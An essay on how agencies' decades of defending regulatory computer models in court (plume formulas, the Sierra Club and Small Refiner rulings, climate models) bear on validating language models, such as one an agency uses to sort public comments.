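# What regulators' long practice of defending computer models implies for validating language models

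## What regulatory models and language models are, and what validating them means

A regulatory model is a computer model whose output a government agency uses to support a rule, a permit or some other decision. Agencies rely on such models because they often have to decide about things they cannot measure, such as the air around a factory not yet built or the groundwater beneath a waste site thousands of years from now. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the states use models to plan for cleaner air, limit what flows into rivers, assess pesticides and decide how far to clean up contaminated land. Wagner, Fisher and Pascual (2010), in *Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation*, judged that most environmental programmes would stop without them. For about fifty years agencies have had to defend these models to the public, scientific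 reviewers and judges. Most of the case law comes from the United States.

A general-purpose language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers almost any written request rather than performing one task. Government agencies have begun to use language models, and some regulators must now supervise companies that build or use them. Both developments raise a question agencies already face with older models, which is how much evidence anyone should have before relying on the output. Gathering that evidence is usually called validation, although scientists have argued for decades about what the word can legitimately mean.

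### What a regulatory model contains

Every regulatory model has inputs, equations that connect them, assumptions that make the equations usable, and a prediction. The Gaussian plume formula is small enough to show all of these at once. It estimates how much pollution reaches the ground directly downwind of a chimney:

C = Q / (π u σy σz) · exp(−H² / (2σz²))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
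|---|---|---|
| C | Concentration at ground level, directly downwind | The result |
| Q | Emission rate: pollutant leaving the chimney each second | 100 g/s |
| u | Average wind speed | 5 m/s |
| σy | Sideways spread of the plume (the standard deviation of its bell curve) | 70 m |
| σz | Vertical spread of the plume, measured in the same way | 32 m |
| H | Effective height: the chimney plus the further rise of the gas | 50 m |

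Venkatram (2008), in *Introduction to AERMOD*, derives the core of the formula from the principle that the amount of pollutant leaving the chimney each second must also pass through any slice across the plume each second. If the pollutant were evenly mixed across a plume of a certain width and height, its concentration would therefore equal the emission rate divided by the product of wind speed, width and height. Real plumes are densest in the middle and thin out towards the edges, roughly along a bell curve, so the formula uses the two spreads in place of a fixed width and height. The exponential term, in which exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets, accounts for the ground's distance below the densest part of the plume.

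With the values in the table, π u σy σz comes to about 35,200 cubic metres per second. Dividing 100 grams per second by that figure gives 0.00284 grams per cubic metre. The exponential term is exp(−1.22), or about 0.295. Multiplying the two gives 0.00084 grams per cubic metre, or about 840 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³).

*Workbook of Atmospheric Dispersion Estimates* (Turner, 1970), a US government manual for air pollution scientists, lists the assumptions behind that figure: the chimney emits steadily, one average wind speed and direction represent the whole layer of air, and none of the gas settles or reacts on the way. The method also assumes that the ground reflects all the gas that reaches it, which doubles the estimate at ground level. Estimating the two spreads takes judgement too, because the user has to pick one of six classes of atmospheric stability from the wind, sunshine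 and cloud cover before reading the spreads off a graph.

According to Venkatram, the graphs' rural curves come largely from an experiment in Nebraska in the summer of 1956, when researchers released sulphur dioxide 70 times, for ten minutes each, over flat stubble and measured it at distances of up to 800 metres. Beyond a kilometre, the curves are extrapolated from a few measurements made in England. Researchers calculated most of the vertical spreads from the measured concentrations, using the plume equation itself, rather than measuring them directly. Turner offered the results as best estimates but "not infallible predictions". He thought that in the better-understood conditions the estimated ground-level concentration should be right to within a factor of three, which for the example means between about 280 and 2,500 µg/m³.

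Wagner and colleagues distinguish mechanistic models, which simulate a physical process, from statistical models, which draw inferences from correlations in data. They note that most regulatory models combine the two. The plume formula, for example, gets its basic form from conservation of mass and its values for the plume's spread from field data. AERMOD, EPA's current model for nearby industrial sources, treats turbulence, hills and buildings in far more detail (EPA, *AERMOD Model Formulation*, 2024), but it too needs weather data, terrain data and choices about how to represent them.

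Poor inputs can do as much damage as poor equations. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) describes an expensive case involving ground-level ozone, which forms when nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds react in sunlight. Regulators can try to reduce it by cutting either ingredient. From the early 1970s to the early 1990s, model results indicated that cutting the organic compounds was the better option, and EPA and Congress mostly did so, with little effect on ozone. A major reason was that the emissions inventories fed into the models were badly incomplete. Until the late 1980s they left out compounds from natural sources such as trees. Once researchers added these for Atlanta and the south-east, controlling nitrogen oxides looked like the better choice. The report concludes that inputs need to be evaluated as carefully as the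 model.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is also a mathematical function, but its makers do not write down the relationships it contains. They start with a network of simple calculations arranged in layers and joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Training software then runs text through the network one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the software shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the weights capture much about grammar, facts, writing styles and patterns of argument.

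Developers then train the model further, using example answers and ratings of its output, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a passage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, attributes a growing share of recent improvement to this later training and to extra computation during use, which lets a model generate intermediate steps before its final answer.

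A user gives the model some text, called a prompt. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The selection often involves a random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

One language model can serve thousands of uses because the prompt, not the program, sets the task. The training text contains summaries, translations, computer code, legal arguments and complaints to government departments, and a network that predicts all of these well can produce all of them. A user can switch tasks by changing the prompt, without changing the weights.

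This makes a language model hard to examine by the methods that suit a plume formula. An engineer who doubts the 840 µg/m³ can point to the vertical spread and ask whether stubble in Nebraska resembles the valley in question. The engineer can't question any single weight in a language model this way, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of these models as poorly understood. In Wagner and colleagues' terms, a language model is at the far statistical end of the range, so it is subject to their caution that the relationships in a statistical model's data may not hold later.

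Wagner and colleagues explain that a regulatory model normally begins with a question, and that question determines which data matter, which assumptions are acceptable and how much detail the model needs. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, exists before anyone has asked the agency's question. An agency can therefore sensibly validate only a particular version of the model, used with a particular prompt for a particular job.

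### Using a language model and supervising one

An agency may rely on a language model's output in its own work, or it may have to judge a language model that someone else built or uses. The two situations call for different evidence, and different people have to produce it.

Public comments are a good example of the first. Under notice and comment, a US agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and answers the significant ones. Some proposals attract thousands of comments. In remarks reported by Government Executive (2026), Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalled that contractors used to photocopy the comments, clip them and sort the clippings into categories. Software now does some of this work. The US Department of Health and Human Services used a language model to tag comments by topic, sentiment and intent, according to *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule*,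 an entry in its inventory of AI uses. It has since retired the tool. The National Law Review noted that EPA's inventory includes a tool, not yet deployed, for finding "substantive material" in comments.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 comments on a proposed rule, and 2,000 of them raise objections that the agency must answer. The others express support or anger, repeat a form letter, or concern another subject. Staff give each comment to a language model with a prompt that describes what counts as an objection and asks whether the comment contains one. They then read the comments the model flags, and hardly anyone reads the rest.

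The agency in this example relies on the language model when telling the public, and perhaps later a court, that it has considered the objections, even though the model neither predicts anything about the physical world nor drafts the rule. If the model misses the one letter that identifies a fatal error in the agency's cost estimate, the agency may never find out that the letter existed.

Parker, Miracle and colleagues at a US national laboratory describe a version of this problem in *Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process* (2024). They asked several language models to divide letters about proposed projects into separate comments and sort them by subject. On one short letter, the models closely matched human reviewers. On another, broadly similar letter, every model returned email headers and signature blocks instead of the writer's points.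 The models date from early 2024 and newer ones are much more capable, so we can infer little from the failure about current performance. But it shows that a good result on one document can be poor evidence of how a model will do on the next. Parker and colleagues warned that when a model fails to recognise a passage, the agency may neither discover nor address the comment in it.

In the second situation, the regulator has to decide whether there is good enough evidence that someone else's language model is reliable. The model might be one that a bank uses to handle complaints or one that a developer releases to the public. The regulator did not choose the model or write the prompts, and may not have seen the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to withhold important information and that tests before release do not reliably predict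 how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Most risk management by developers is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

Regulators do have experience judging models that other people run. Under the Clean Air Act, states use models to show that their air will meet national standards by a deadline, and they risk losing federal highway money if they cannot. But EPA names its preferred air quality models in its own regulations, so its reviewers know the model before a state submits results, an advantage that supervisors of language models lack. The distinction between defending one's own model and judging someone else's also blurs when an agency buys a commercial language model, because the agency must then answer for the output of a system whose construction it may know only from the outside.

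### Fitness for a use, not truth

*Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) made the classic case against claiming too much for a model. At the time, US agencies were using models to assess whether a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would be safe, and official definitions described a validated model as one that reflects the real world. Oreskes and her colleagues argued that nobody can show that a model does this.

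Their first reason is that a proof requires a closed system, in which every relevant element is known. They give the example of someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the person goes out because of a death in the family. The statement honestly described the person's intention but was incomplete. Models of natural systems are always incomplete in this way, since their inputs are only partly known and their assumptions may not hold at another site.

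A second difficulty is that different models can produce the same result. In the plume formula, changing the wind speed from 5 to 4 m/s and the sideways spread from 70 to 87.5 metres leaves the answer at 840 µg/m³. A monitor reading of exactly 840 would match both versions, so the modeller could not use it to tell which was right. Two errors can cancel each other, and the modeller may have no way to notice.

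Agreement with observations can therefore support a model but cannot prove it. Oreskes and colleagues call this support confirmation and stress that it comes in degrees, with more observations, and more varied ones, making a model more credible. But a model that matches past observations may still predict poorly. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater studies in which later checks found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately.

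Oreskes and colleagues remarked in passing, long before today's language models, that the same limits probably applied to many "artificial intelligence models". Their reasoning carries over to language models. A model might find the right comments in a trial because objections in that trial happened to be long and full of citations. It would then miss a two-line objection from a farmer. But the comment task is easier to check than a waste repository in one important respect, because people can read a sample of the comments and decide which contain objections.

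*Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) described a literature in which some authors considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. Much of the disagreement eases if validation means gathering evidence that a model is reliable enough for a stated use. For example, if an estimate can be off by Turner's factor of three, 840 µg/m³ is good enough to clear a chimney when the legal limit is 10,000, because even three times the estimate is well below the limit. If the limit is 1,000, the same estimate from the same formula is little help, because the true concentration could be on either side of it.

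Oreskes and colleagues were wary of this solution as well. They observed that calling a model adequate for complying with a regulation leaves open whether the regulation itself is adequate, and that someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable. The objection is sound, but agencies should treat it as a demand to meet rather than a reason to give up on fitness for use. No test can determine how many of the 2,000 objections an agency may acceptably miss. That is a judgement about fairness and law, and the agency should make it openly, before it sees how well the language model performs.

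In 2007 the National Research Council committee reported that people close to modelling had largely stopped regarding models as generators of truth and had come to see them as tools. But three years later, Wagner and colleagues found that legislators, officials and judges still widely treated models as "answer machines". Environmental programmes required single numbers, and a model's uncertainties looked like defects or distractions. Wagner and colleagues saw this leading to opposite mistakes. Most often, people trusted the number and examined the model too little. In other cases they examined the model, were dismayed by its assumptions and judgement calls, and rejected it altogether, losing whatever they could have learned from it.

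Language models invite both blind trust and outright rejection, perhaps more strongly than plume formulas do, because they answer any question in fluent sentences and their inner workings do little to reassure a sceptic who examines them. Agencies' long experience with older models offers six working standards for avoiding both mistakes: disclosing the model, matching it to its intended use, testing it against known outcomes, varying its inputs, submitting it to outside review, and explaining why anyone should believe its output.

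## How courts review an agency's computer model

When someone sues over a rule that relies on a computer model, judges decide whether the agency acted reasonably in relying on the model, not whether the model is right. In the United States, most of these cases come under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how federal agencies make decisions, which requires courts to set aside agency actions that are "arbitrary and capricious". An agency fails this test if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooked an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or reached a conclusion so implausible that a difference of expert opinion could not explain it.

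McGarity and Wagner (2003), in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, examined thirty years of such challenges to EPA's rules. They found that courts usually upheld a model if the agency had fully explained its choices, especially the disputed ones. When EPA lost, it had almost always given a vague answer to a plausible, well-documented criticism. Their survey leaves out most economic models and nearly all agencies other than EPA, so it is a better guide to disputes over air, water and waste than to other fields.

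### When a challenger can go to court

Courts review an agency's model only when they review a "final" action that relies on it. A final action is generally a decision with direct legal consequences for the person suing. If EPA uses a model to support a rule or permit, a challenger can attack the model once EPA issues the rule or permit. If EPA uses the model only to set its own priorities, courts will normally refuse to hear the case.

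It is less clear whether courts can review an agency's decision to publish a model's results. EPA once published an assessment that classed second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen. The tobacco industry sued, although Congress had given EPA no power to regulate indoor air. In *Flue-Cured Tobacco* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled that the assessment had no direct legal consequences. Other governments might restrict smoking because of it, but those would be their own decisions. McGarity and Wagner report that the judges thought people who object to an agency's research should pursue their objections through politics.

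A court can also reject a challenge to a model because it came too late. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national environmental rules, did this in *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. U.S. E.P.A* (1985). EPA had used a model to score contaminated sites and decide which ones to put on a national priority list. It adopted the model in July 1982, and the law gave challengers ninety days to sue. Several companies sued only after their sites appeared on the list in September 1983. The court ruled that they had missed the deadline, so a company may have to challenge a model before anyone has applied it to that company.

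These rules would make it hard to challenge a language model that an agency uses internally. If an agency buys a tool to sort public comments, a critic probably can't sue over the purchase or the tool's error rate. The critic has to wait for the final rule and then argue that the agency ignored an objection to the tool. The court would review the agency's failure to respond rather than the tool itself.

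Models used in enforcement, by contrast, generally do not have to go through peer review or public comment, according to EPA's training module *The Legal Aspects of Modeling*. But a court has to accept the model before it will penalise anyone based on the results.

### Comments and the record

The outcome depends largely on what both sides wrote before the lawsuit. An agency proposing a rule must tell the public which model it plans to use and give people enough information to criticise it. EPA lost *McLouth Steel* (1988) because it had never opened a groundwater model to comment. Critics must raise their objections during the comment period. If they don't, a court will probably uphold the model whatever its faults.

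The agency must answer significant comments, usually in the preamble, the explanation it publishes with the final rule. Roughly speaking, a comment is significant if it would, if correct, give the agency a reason to change the rule. The agency does not have to agree with the comment, and it can give a single answer to many identical ones.

This duty makes a language model's mistakes more serious when an agency uses it to sort comments. If the model in the earlier example found 1,990 of the 2,000 objections, its 99.5 per cent success rate would not excuse the agency for failing to answer a significant comment among the ten the model missed. Before relying on such a tool, an agency therefore needs to know which kinds of objection it misses as well as how many.

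Judges review the decision on the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it made the decision. They do not run the model, and they generally disregard evidence that turned up later. McGarity and Wagner describe a court that refused to look at a new report contradicting the studies behind an EPA model. In another case, EPA had used an outdated safe dose for mercury in its water quality guidance for the Great Lakes. The science had changed shortly before EPA finished, and EPA was working to a court-ordered deadline. The judges accepted the old figure because EPA had mentioned the new evidence and later told states they could use it. A court was less forgiving of the Department of Energy, calling its information "antique" because the department had taken so long over efficiency standards for household appliances.

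An agency using a language model could expect similar treatment. Developers release new versions every few months, and an agency that tested one version carefully should not have to start again because a better one appears the week before the final rule. Its defense would be weaker if it had known for a year that the old version missed a whole class of comments.

Case (1982), in *Problems in Judicial Review Arising From the Use of Computer Models*, asked whether judges had the expertise and resources to properly review agency decisions based on computer models. Case, a lawyer with a physics degree, thought they could manage with help. Some courts had hired their own experts, and others had asked the parties for a joint technical appendix or for explanatory briefs after the hearing. But most challenges under the Clean Air Act go straight to the appeals courts, which cannot hold hearings to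 take evidence, so their judges depend heavily on what the agency and its critics have already written.

### What Sierra Club and Small Refiner require

The general rule comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). In 1979 EPA issued limits on sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. Plants burning high-sulphur coal had to remove 90 per cent of potential emissions, but those burning low-sulphur coal could remove as little as 70 per cent. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted the stricter figure to apply to all new plants.

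EPA defended its choice with projections for 1995 from an economic model of the electricity industry. The model projected national emissions of about 20.6 million tons under either option. It also projected that the variable standard would cost $3.6 billion a year more than the old rules, and the uniform standard $4.1 billion more.

The seemingly odd result that a stricter standard would not produce cleaner air depended on an assumption that electricity companies minimise their costs. If new plants are expensive to build and run, companies will keep their old, dirtier plants running longer, and the extra pollution can cancel out the gain from the new plants. The Sierra Club called this a "perverse hypothesis". The judges answered that they could hardly think of another assumption about the companies' behaviour to replace it.

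The judges were still wary of the model. They wrote that such models are "at best imperfect and subject to manipulation", and that a slight change in a key assumption can change the results drastically. They upheld EPA's use of it mainly because EPA had described the model and its main assumptions in the proposal, asked for comments, revised some assumptions, run the model again and discussed the criticisms in the final rule. They said they had read EPA's explanation "within the limits of our competence" to check that it was consistent and reasonable.

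The court therefore required an agency that relies on a model to disclose its data and assumptions, consider public comments, admit any uncertainty, and take responsibility for the decision instead of leaving it to the computer. The agency must also show a rational connection between the model's inputs, assumptions and results and the agency's conclusions. If critics object to the model, the agency must give a "complete analytic defense" of it.

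Later events in the same case tested the condition about responsibility. After EPA issued the rule, the Sierra Club argued that the model assumed oil prices that were too low and too much growth in nuclear power. EPA ran the model again with higher oil prices, and the results changed little. When it also assumed slower nuclear growth, the model for the first time projected lower emissions under the uniform standard than under the variable one. The difference was 100,000 tons, about half of one per cent of the national total in the original projections, and EPA put the extra cost at $1.8 billion. EPA kept the variable standard and explained why, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the explanation. EPA would have had to reverse its decision if it had simply adopted whichever option the model showed to be cleaner.

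EPA did not model the 70 per cent minimum, or a newer and cheaper way of cleaning the exhaust gas, until after the comment period had closed. The judges thought another round of comments might have been wiser, but they let the rule stand because the public had already commented on the method and on a range of similar options. The Clean Air Act also allowed them to overturn a rule for a procedural error only if the error was likely to have made a significant difference.

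Two years later the same court considered a simpler complaint, that a model left too much out. EPA had tightened the limit on lead in petrol from small refineries, using a Department of Energy economic model to judge whether they could comply. Wald (1983), writing for the court in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA*, accepted that every model simplifies the world. The court would look for evidence that the agency was "conscious of the limits of the model", but would let the agency weigh the cost of a more elaborate model against the crudeness of a simple one. It would reverse only if the simplification made the agency's conclusions unreasonable.

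The refiners' best point was that EPA had averaged all small refineries together, although some lacked the equipment to raise the octane of petrol without lead. But EPA had documented a working market in which those refineries could buy the ingredients they needed, or lead credits from others. The court was more lenient about the limit itself, 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. EPA had explained why it wanted a lower limit but had not properly explained the health reasons for choosing that number. The judges decided that EPA had been terse but not "intolerably mute", because they found enough of an explanation elsewhere in the record.

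Neither decision requires an agency to prove its model true, but the duty to explain the assumptions and methodology used in preparing the model is harder to meet with a language model. EPA could explain its model in *Sierra Club* because it knew what the model assumed about oil prices, nuclear power and company behaviour. An agency that rents a commercial language model can explain its prompt, its choice of version and its own tests, but it cannot list the assumptions in the model's weights. The courts have not settled whether thorough testing could make up for that gap.

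### When the agency has to defend the model

The challenger bears the burden at the start of a case, and courts presume that the agency acted in good faith. Arguing that a model could be more accurate seldom helps. According to McGarity and Wagner, most of the early lawsuits against EPA's air models complained of large errors, and most failed because the challengers could not point to a substantially better model. In one case, EPA's model had a wide margin of error, but the court accepted the agency's reply that the errors mainly affected short-term concentrations and that its cautious assumptions made up for them.

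Attacks on the data rarely succeed either. Industry groups objected that EPA's Great Lakes guidance let officials regulate a discharge based on a single measurement. The court upheld the guidance, partly because officials first had to find that the measurement was valid and representative. Another court let EPA rely on old and poorly explained Russian studies of a chemical, partly because no later research contradicted them. When qualified experts disagree, judges nearly always leave the choice to the agency. EPA's training module traces this attitude to *Baltimore Gas* (1983), in which the Supreme Court said a court should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science.

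If a challenger produces evidence that the model fails in a particular situation, the agency must respond with evidence of its own, not speculation. Courts have said since *Eagle-Picher* that an agency need not justify a model separately for every chemical it covers, but must provide a "full analytical defense" if someone challenges the model.

In *Appalachian Power* (2001), EPA had based emissions limits partly on a model's predictions of how much electricity use would grow. The court agreed that EPA was entitled to use a general model for this purpose. But the model predicted a decrease in use that the available evidence directly contradicted, and EPA could not explain why it had trusted the model after seeing a result that looked plainly wrong. The court sent that part of the decision back to the agency. A vaguer complaint, that the model should have drawn finer distinctions, failed because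 the challengers gave no evidence that these would have affected the outcome.

The refiners in *Small Refiner* also made a specific criticism, but they lost. EPA had investigated the problem they raised and found a reason why it did not matter. In *Appalachian Power*, the model's output conflicted with the evidence, and EPA had no explanation for the conflict.

In *Leather Industries*, the court set aside EPA limits on pollutants in sewage sludge because the agency had neglected seemingly small details. EPA acknowledged that farmers and others spread heat-dried sludge on land at a significantly different rate from other kinds, but it used one general rate anyway. It also assumed that a small child might eat the sludge in a busy public place, although the evidence suggested that much of it went to sites where few people would touch it. EPA argued that such a complicated rule should not require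 a separate analysis for children who eat sludge on highway medians. The court replied that it was asking for a rational basis, not precise refinement.

EPA lost several other cases because it applied a model to a substance, kind of waste or place that the model did not suit. McGarity and Wagner found that even courts that usually defer to agencies gave them little leeway on this point.

How thoroughly an agency must defend a model also depends on how it uses the output. The D.C. Circuit said in *Eagle-Picher* that it would have upheld the scoring model even if the companies had sued on time. EPA knew the model was crude and used it only for a quick, cheap first look at which sites might need attention.

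A language model that sorts comments also makes only a first cut, but it has a weaker claim to the same tolerance if staff never read the comments it leaves unflagged. Congress required EPA to revise its list of sites at least once a year, so EPA could correct an omission later. Staff who never read the unflagged comments have no second chance to catch an omission before the final rule. The agency could get closer to the situation in *Eagle-Picher* by having people read a random sample of those comments.

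A challenger could also find a specific failure unusually easily. Testing EPA's electricity forecasts required data on power use across whole states, but a critic of a comment-sorting tool only has to find one serious objection that the agency never answered, and the person who sent it has reason to help. The agency would then need to show that the objection was insignificant or that it had been answered elsewhere. The agency should have test results ready before it issues the rule, because courts give little weight to justifications that an agency first offers in its legal briefs.

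### What happens when the agency loses

A court that finds fault with a model usually remands the decision, which means sending it back to the agency for more work. It may also vacate the rule, which ends the rule's legal force. The court does not choose a better model itself.

A remand can require very little. In *Appalachian Power* the judges asked EPA to explain why results that looked arbitrary were reasonable, so EPA could keep its figures if it justified them. In a case about phosphorus in New York's reservoirs, the court accepted EPA's model but asked why EPA had expressed the limits as annual loads when the statute referred to daily ones. An agency can also ask for a remand itself. When industry groups found an arithmetical mistake in a health value for industrial chemicals called PCBs, EPA asked the court to remand the calculation, and it published a corrected rule before the court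 had decided the rest of the case.

Losing a case delays an agency and creates uncertainty, but it doesn't necessarily improve the model. Since judges mostly assess the explanation, a mediocre model that an agency has explained carefully can survive review when a better but less carefully explained one fails. Anyone designing standards for language models should therefore be cautious about treating survival in court as evidence of accuracy.

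### Inconsistent rulings

Some judges have demanded far more than *Sierra Club* suggests. *Gulf South Insulation*, also decided in 1983, concerned the Consumer Product Safety Commission's ban on urea-formaldehyde foam insulation in homes and schools. The commission had measured formaldehyde in houses and combined the measurements with cancer data from a rat experiment in a risk model called Global 79. It estimated that living in a home with the foam for nine years would add between 0 and 51 cases of cancer per million people. An appeals court struck down the ban. The court wrote, "To make precise estimates, precise data are required," and called it bad science to rely on one experiment with 240 animals.

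The court was right to criticize the sample of houses. About two-thirds of them had already been the subject of complaints about the smell, so these houses were probably worse than average. The court's demand for precision is harder to defend, because the statute didn't explicitly require a precise estimate and other courts have regularly accepted animal experiments as evidence of risks to people. McGarity and Wagner think the wording of the statute may partly explain why this court differed from the others. The statute required the commission to weigh costs against benefits, and it required courts to look for "substantial evidence", which this court took to be a stricter test than the usual one.

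Another outlier came in the tobacco industry's case, which the appeals court later dismissed. In 1998 the trial judge condemned EPA's assessment of second-hand smoke on several grounds. EPA had pooled the results of many studies without properly explaining why it left some out, so the judge suspected that it had picked the ones it liked. After an earlier draft, EPA had also switched from the customary 95 per cent confidence interval to a 90 per cent one without explaining the change in its record. The switch made it easier for a result to count as statistically significant.

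McGarity and Wagner regard the ruling as unusually harsh, and the appeals court reversed it without deciding whether the criticisms were right. But the point about the confidence interval is good and applies directly to language models. An agency that lowers the pass mark for a model after seeing its results should expect people to ask why.

Other courts have instead deferred too much to the agency. In two Clean Air Act cases, judges accepted EPA's assurance that its models were better than the challengers' without asking for any technical support.

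Critics disagree about which error is worse. Case worried that judges would defer too readily. Judges are supposed to examine an agency's facts closely while leaving its policy choices alone, but a computer model mixes the two and makes the facts harder to examine. Case concluded that judges should sometimes defer less to decisions based on models, at least on questions they can separate from policy.

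McGarity and Wagner were more concerned about judges who reject reasonable assumptions for lack of proof, because such rulings punish an agency for being candid. They found that EPA had sometimes reacted by concealing its models' weaknesses, then lost before more typical judges because it had not explained them. They also cite research by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, which found that strict judicial review was one of the main reasons the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration largely gave up writing general safety rules and turned to recalling defective cars case by case.

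Both concerns are reasonable, but the second should worry users of language models more. A careful agency will publish its tool's error rate, and opponents will cite it in court. If judges treat any admitted error as a reason to strike down a rule, agencies will learn not to measure errors. In *Sierra Club*, however, the judges said that EPA's awareness of its model's limits had reassured them.

### Recent Supreme Court decisions

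In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, the case under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of any ambiguous statute it administered. The Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. It also noted that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires them to defer to agencies on findings of fact and on policy.

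Most disputes about models concern facts, so *Loper Bright* largely leaves the way courts review them unchanged. It matters for assumptions that depend on what a statute allows. Suppose EPA has no data on the effects of a chemical at low doses and assumes, to be safe, that any dose does some harm. In 2003 McGarity and Wagner argued that courts should give *Chevron* deference to such assumptions if they were consistent with the statute. *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide independently whether the statute lets EPA err on the side of caution. If it does, they should still defer to EPA's scientific reasons for choosing one dose-response curve over another.

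An agency's use of language models to read comments also raises a question of law and a question of fact. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the comments they receive, and the legal question is whether software can do part of the considering. Judges owed agencies no deference on that question even under *Chevron*, because no single agency administers the Act. The factual question is how well the software identified objections, and a court should respect a careful test of that.

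In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court called for more deference. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The D.C. Circuit overturned the approval, partly because the board had not fully analysed the effects of the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. It told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of an environmental study, as long as those choices are reasonable.

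That should help an agency whose critics want a larger or more detailed model. But the case arose under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not dictate their decisions. Courts may look more closely at a model that an agency uses to impose costs on an industry.

Courts may also be less willing to accept an agency's failure to explain itself. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a plan to reduce ozone-forming pollution that drifts from state to state. EPA had set the plan's limits for 23 states together, based on the point at which further spending on controls would bring much less improvement downwind. Commenters warned that the result might change if some states dropped out. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, orders from other courts had removed 12 of them. Five justices concluded that EPA had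 probably acted arbitrarily, because it had never properly explained why the same limits still made sense for the remaining states.

Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly enough to require an answer. She also thought EPA's method probably did not depend on how many states took part, in which case a full reply would have changed nothing. The ruling was preliminary, and the majority did not find that EPA's figures were wrong, but the ruling still halted a national programme over this objection. A language model told to flag clear objections might well have missed it too.

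## How climate and economic models have fared when challenged

An agency can eventually check a model of the air around a chimney by measuring the air, but it has to act on a climate projection for 2100 decades before anyone can check it. Researchers can, however, compare older projections with the warming that followed. Economic models, from forecasts of car sales to the ones the Federal Reserve uses to test banks against a recession, have a different weakness because they predict what people will do, and people may change their behaviour in response to the rule. Judges have usually asked whether the agency explained its reliance on the model, as they do with any other model, but the agency has more to explain when a model's predictions extend decades ahead or depend on human behaviour.

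### Climate models as one kind of evidence

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must regulate a pollutant from new vehicles if it finds that the pollutant contributes to air pollution that may reasonably be expected to endanger public health or welfare. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* calls this judgement an endangerment finding. EPA made one for greenhouse gases in 2009. Several states and industry groups sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012).

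EPA had concluded that human emissions were very likely the main cause of recent warming, and it supported this with three kinds of evidence. The first was basic physics. For instance, the lowest layer of the atmosphere had warmed while the layer above it cooled, as greenhouse gases should make them do. The second was the historical record, which suggested that recent decades were unusually warm. The third was climate models, in which scientists could reproduce the observed warming only when they included human emissions.

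In this part of the argument the models explained the past, so the judges could accept the main conclusion without trusting any particular forecast. Anyone who found a flaw in the models would still have had to account for the physics and the temperature records. But when a language model sorts public comments, its output is usually the only evidence of what the unread comments contain.

The industry groups left much of the evidence unchallenged but argued that it was too uncertain. The D.C. Circuit answered that Congress had told EPA to prevent harm, which the agency could not do if it had to wait for certainty. Texas wanted EPA to state the concentration at which greenhouse gases become dangerous. The court held that the law required no such number, because danger depends on how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is.

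The challengers also accused EPA of delegating its judgement to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, and to two American bodies. The court replied that EPA had examined how these bodies worked before relying on them, and that it did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom". By then, critics had found two mistakes in an IPCC report, about how much of the Netherlands lies below sea level and how fast Himalayan glaciers are shrinking, but EPA had not relied on either figure.

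### What the 2026 repeal rests on

In February 2026 EPA revoked the endangerment finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It had proposed to argue, among other things, that the science was weaker than it had seemed in 2009, and had drawn on a report by an Energy Department working group. The final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), does not rely on either. EPA wrote that it still had concerns about the science but did not need to resolve them.

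EPA gave three other reasons. It now interprets "air pollution" in this part of the Act to mean pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorise an agency to decide matters of great economic and political importance. Finally, it argued that vehicle standards are futile because they would barely affect the climate. EPA says each reason is sufficient on its own. Only the futility argument depends on climate models.

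To make that argument, EPA estimated the emissions from American cars and lorries with two of its own vehicle models. It then ran FaIR, a simplified climate model, with and without those emissions, using a mid-range scenario for the rest of the world. It put the temperature difference into BRICK, a sea-level model.

| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected warming after 2027 | 0.53 °C | 1.28 °C |
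| Warming avoided if all US vehicle emissions stopped | 0.013 °C | 0.037 °C |
| Sea-level rise avoided | 0.09 cm | 1.4 cm |

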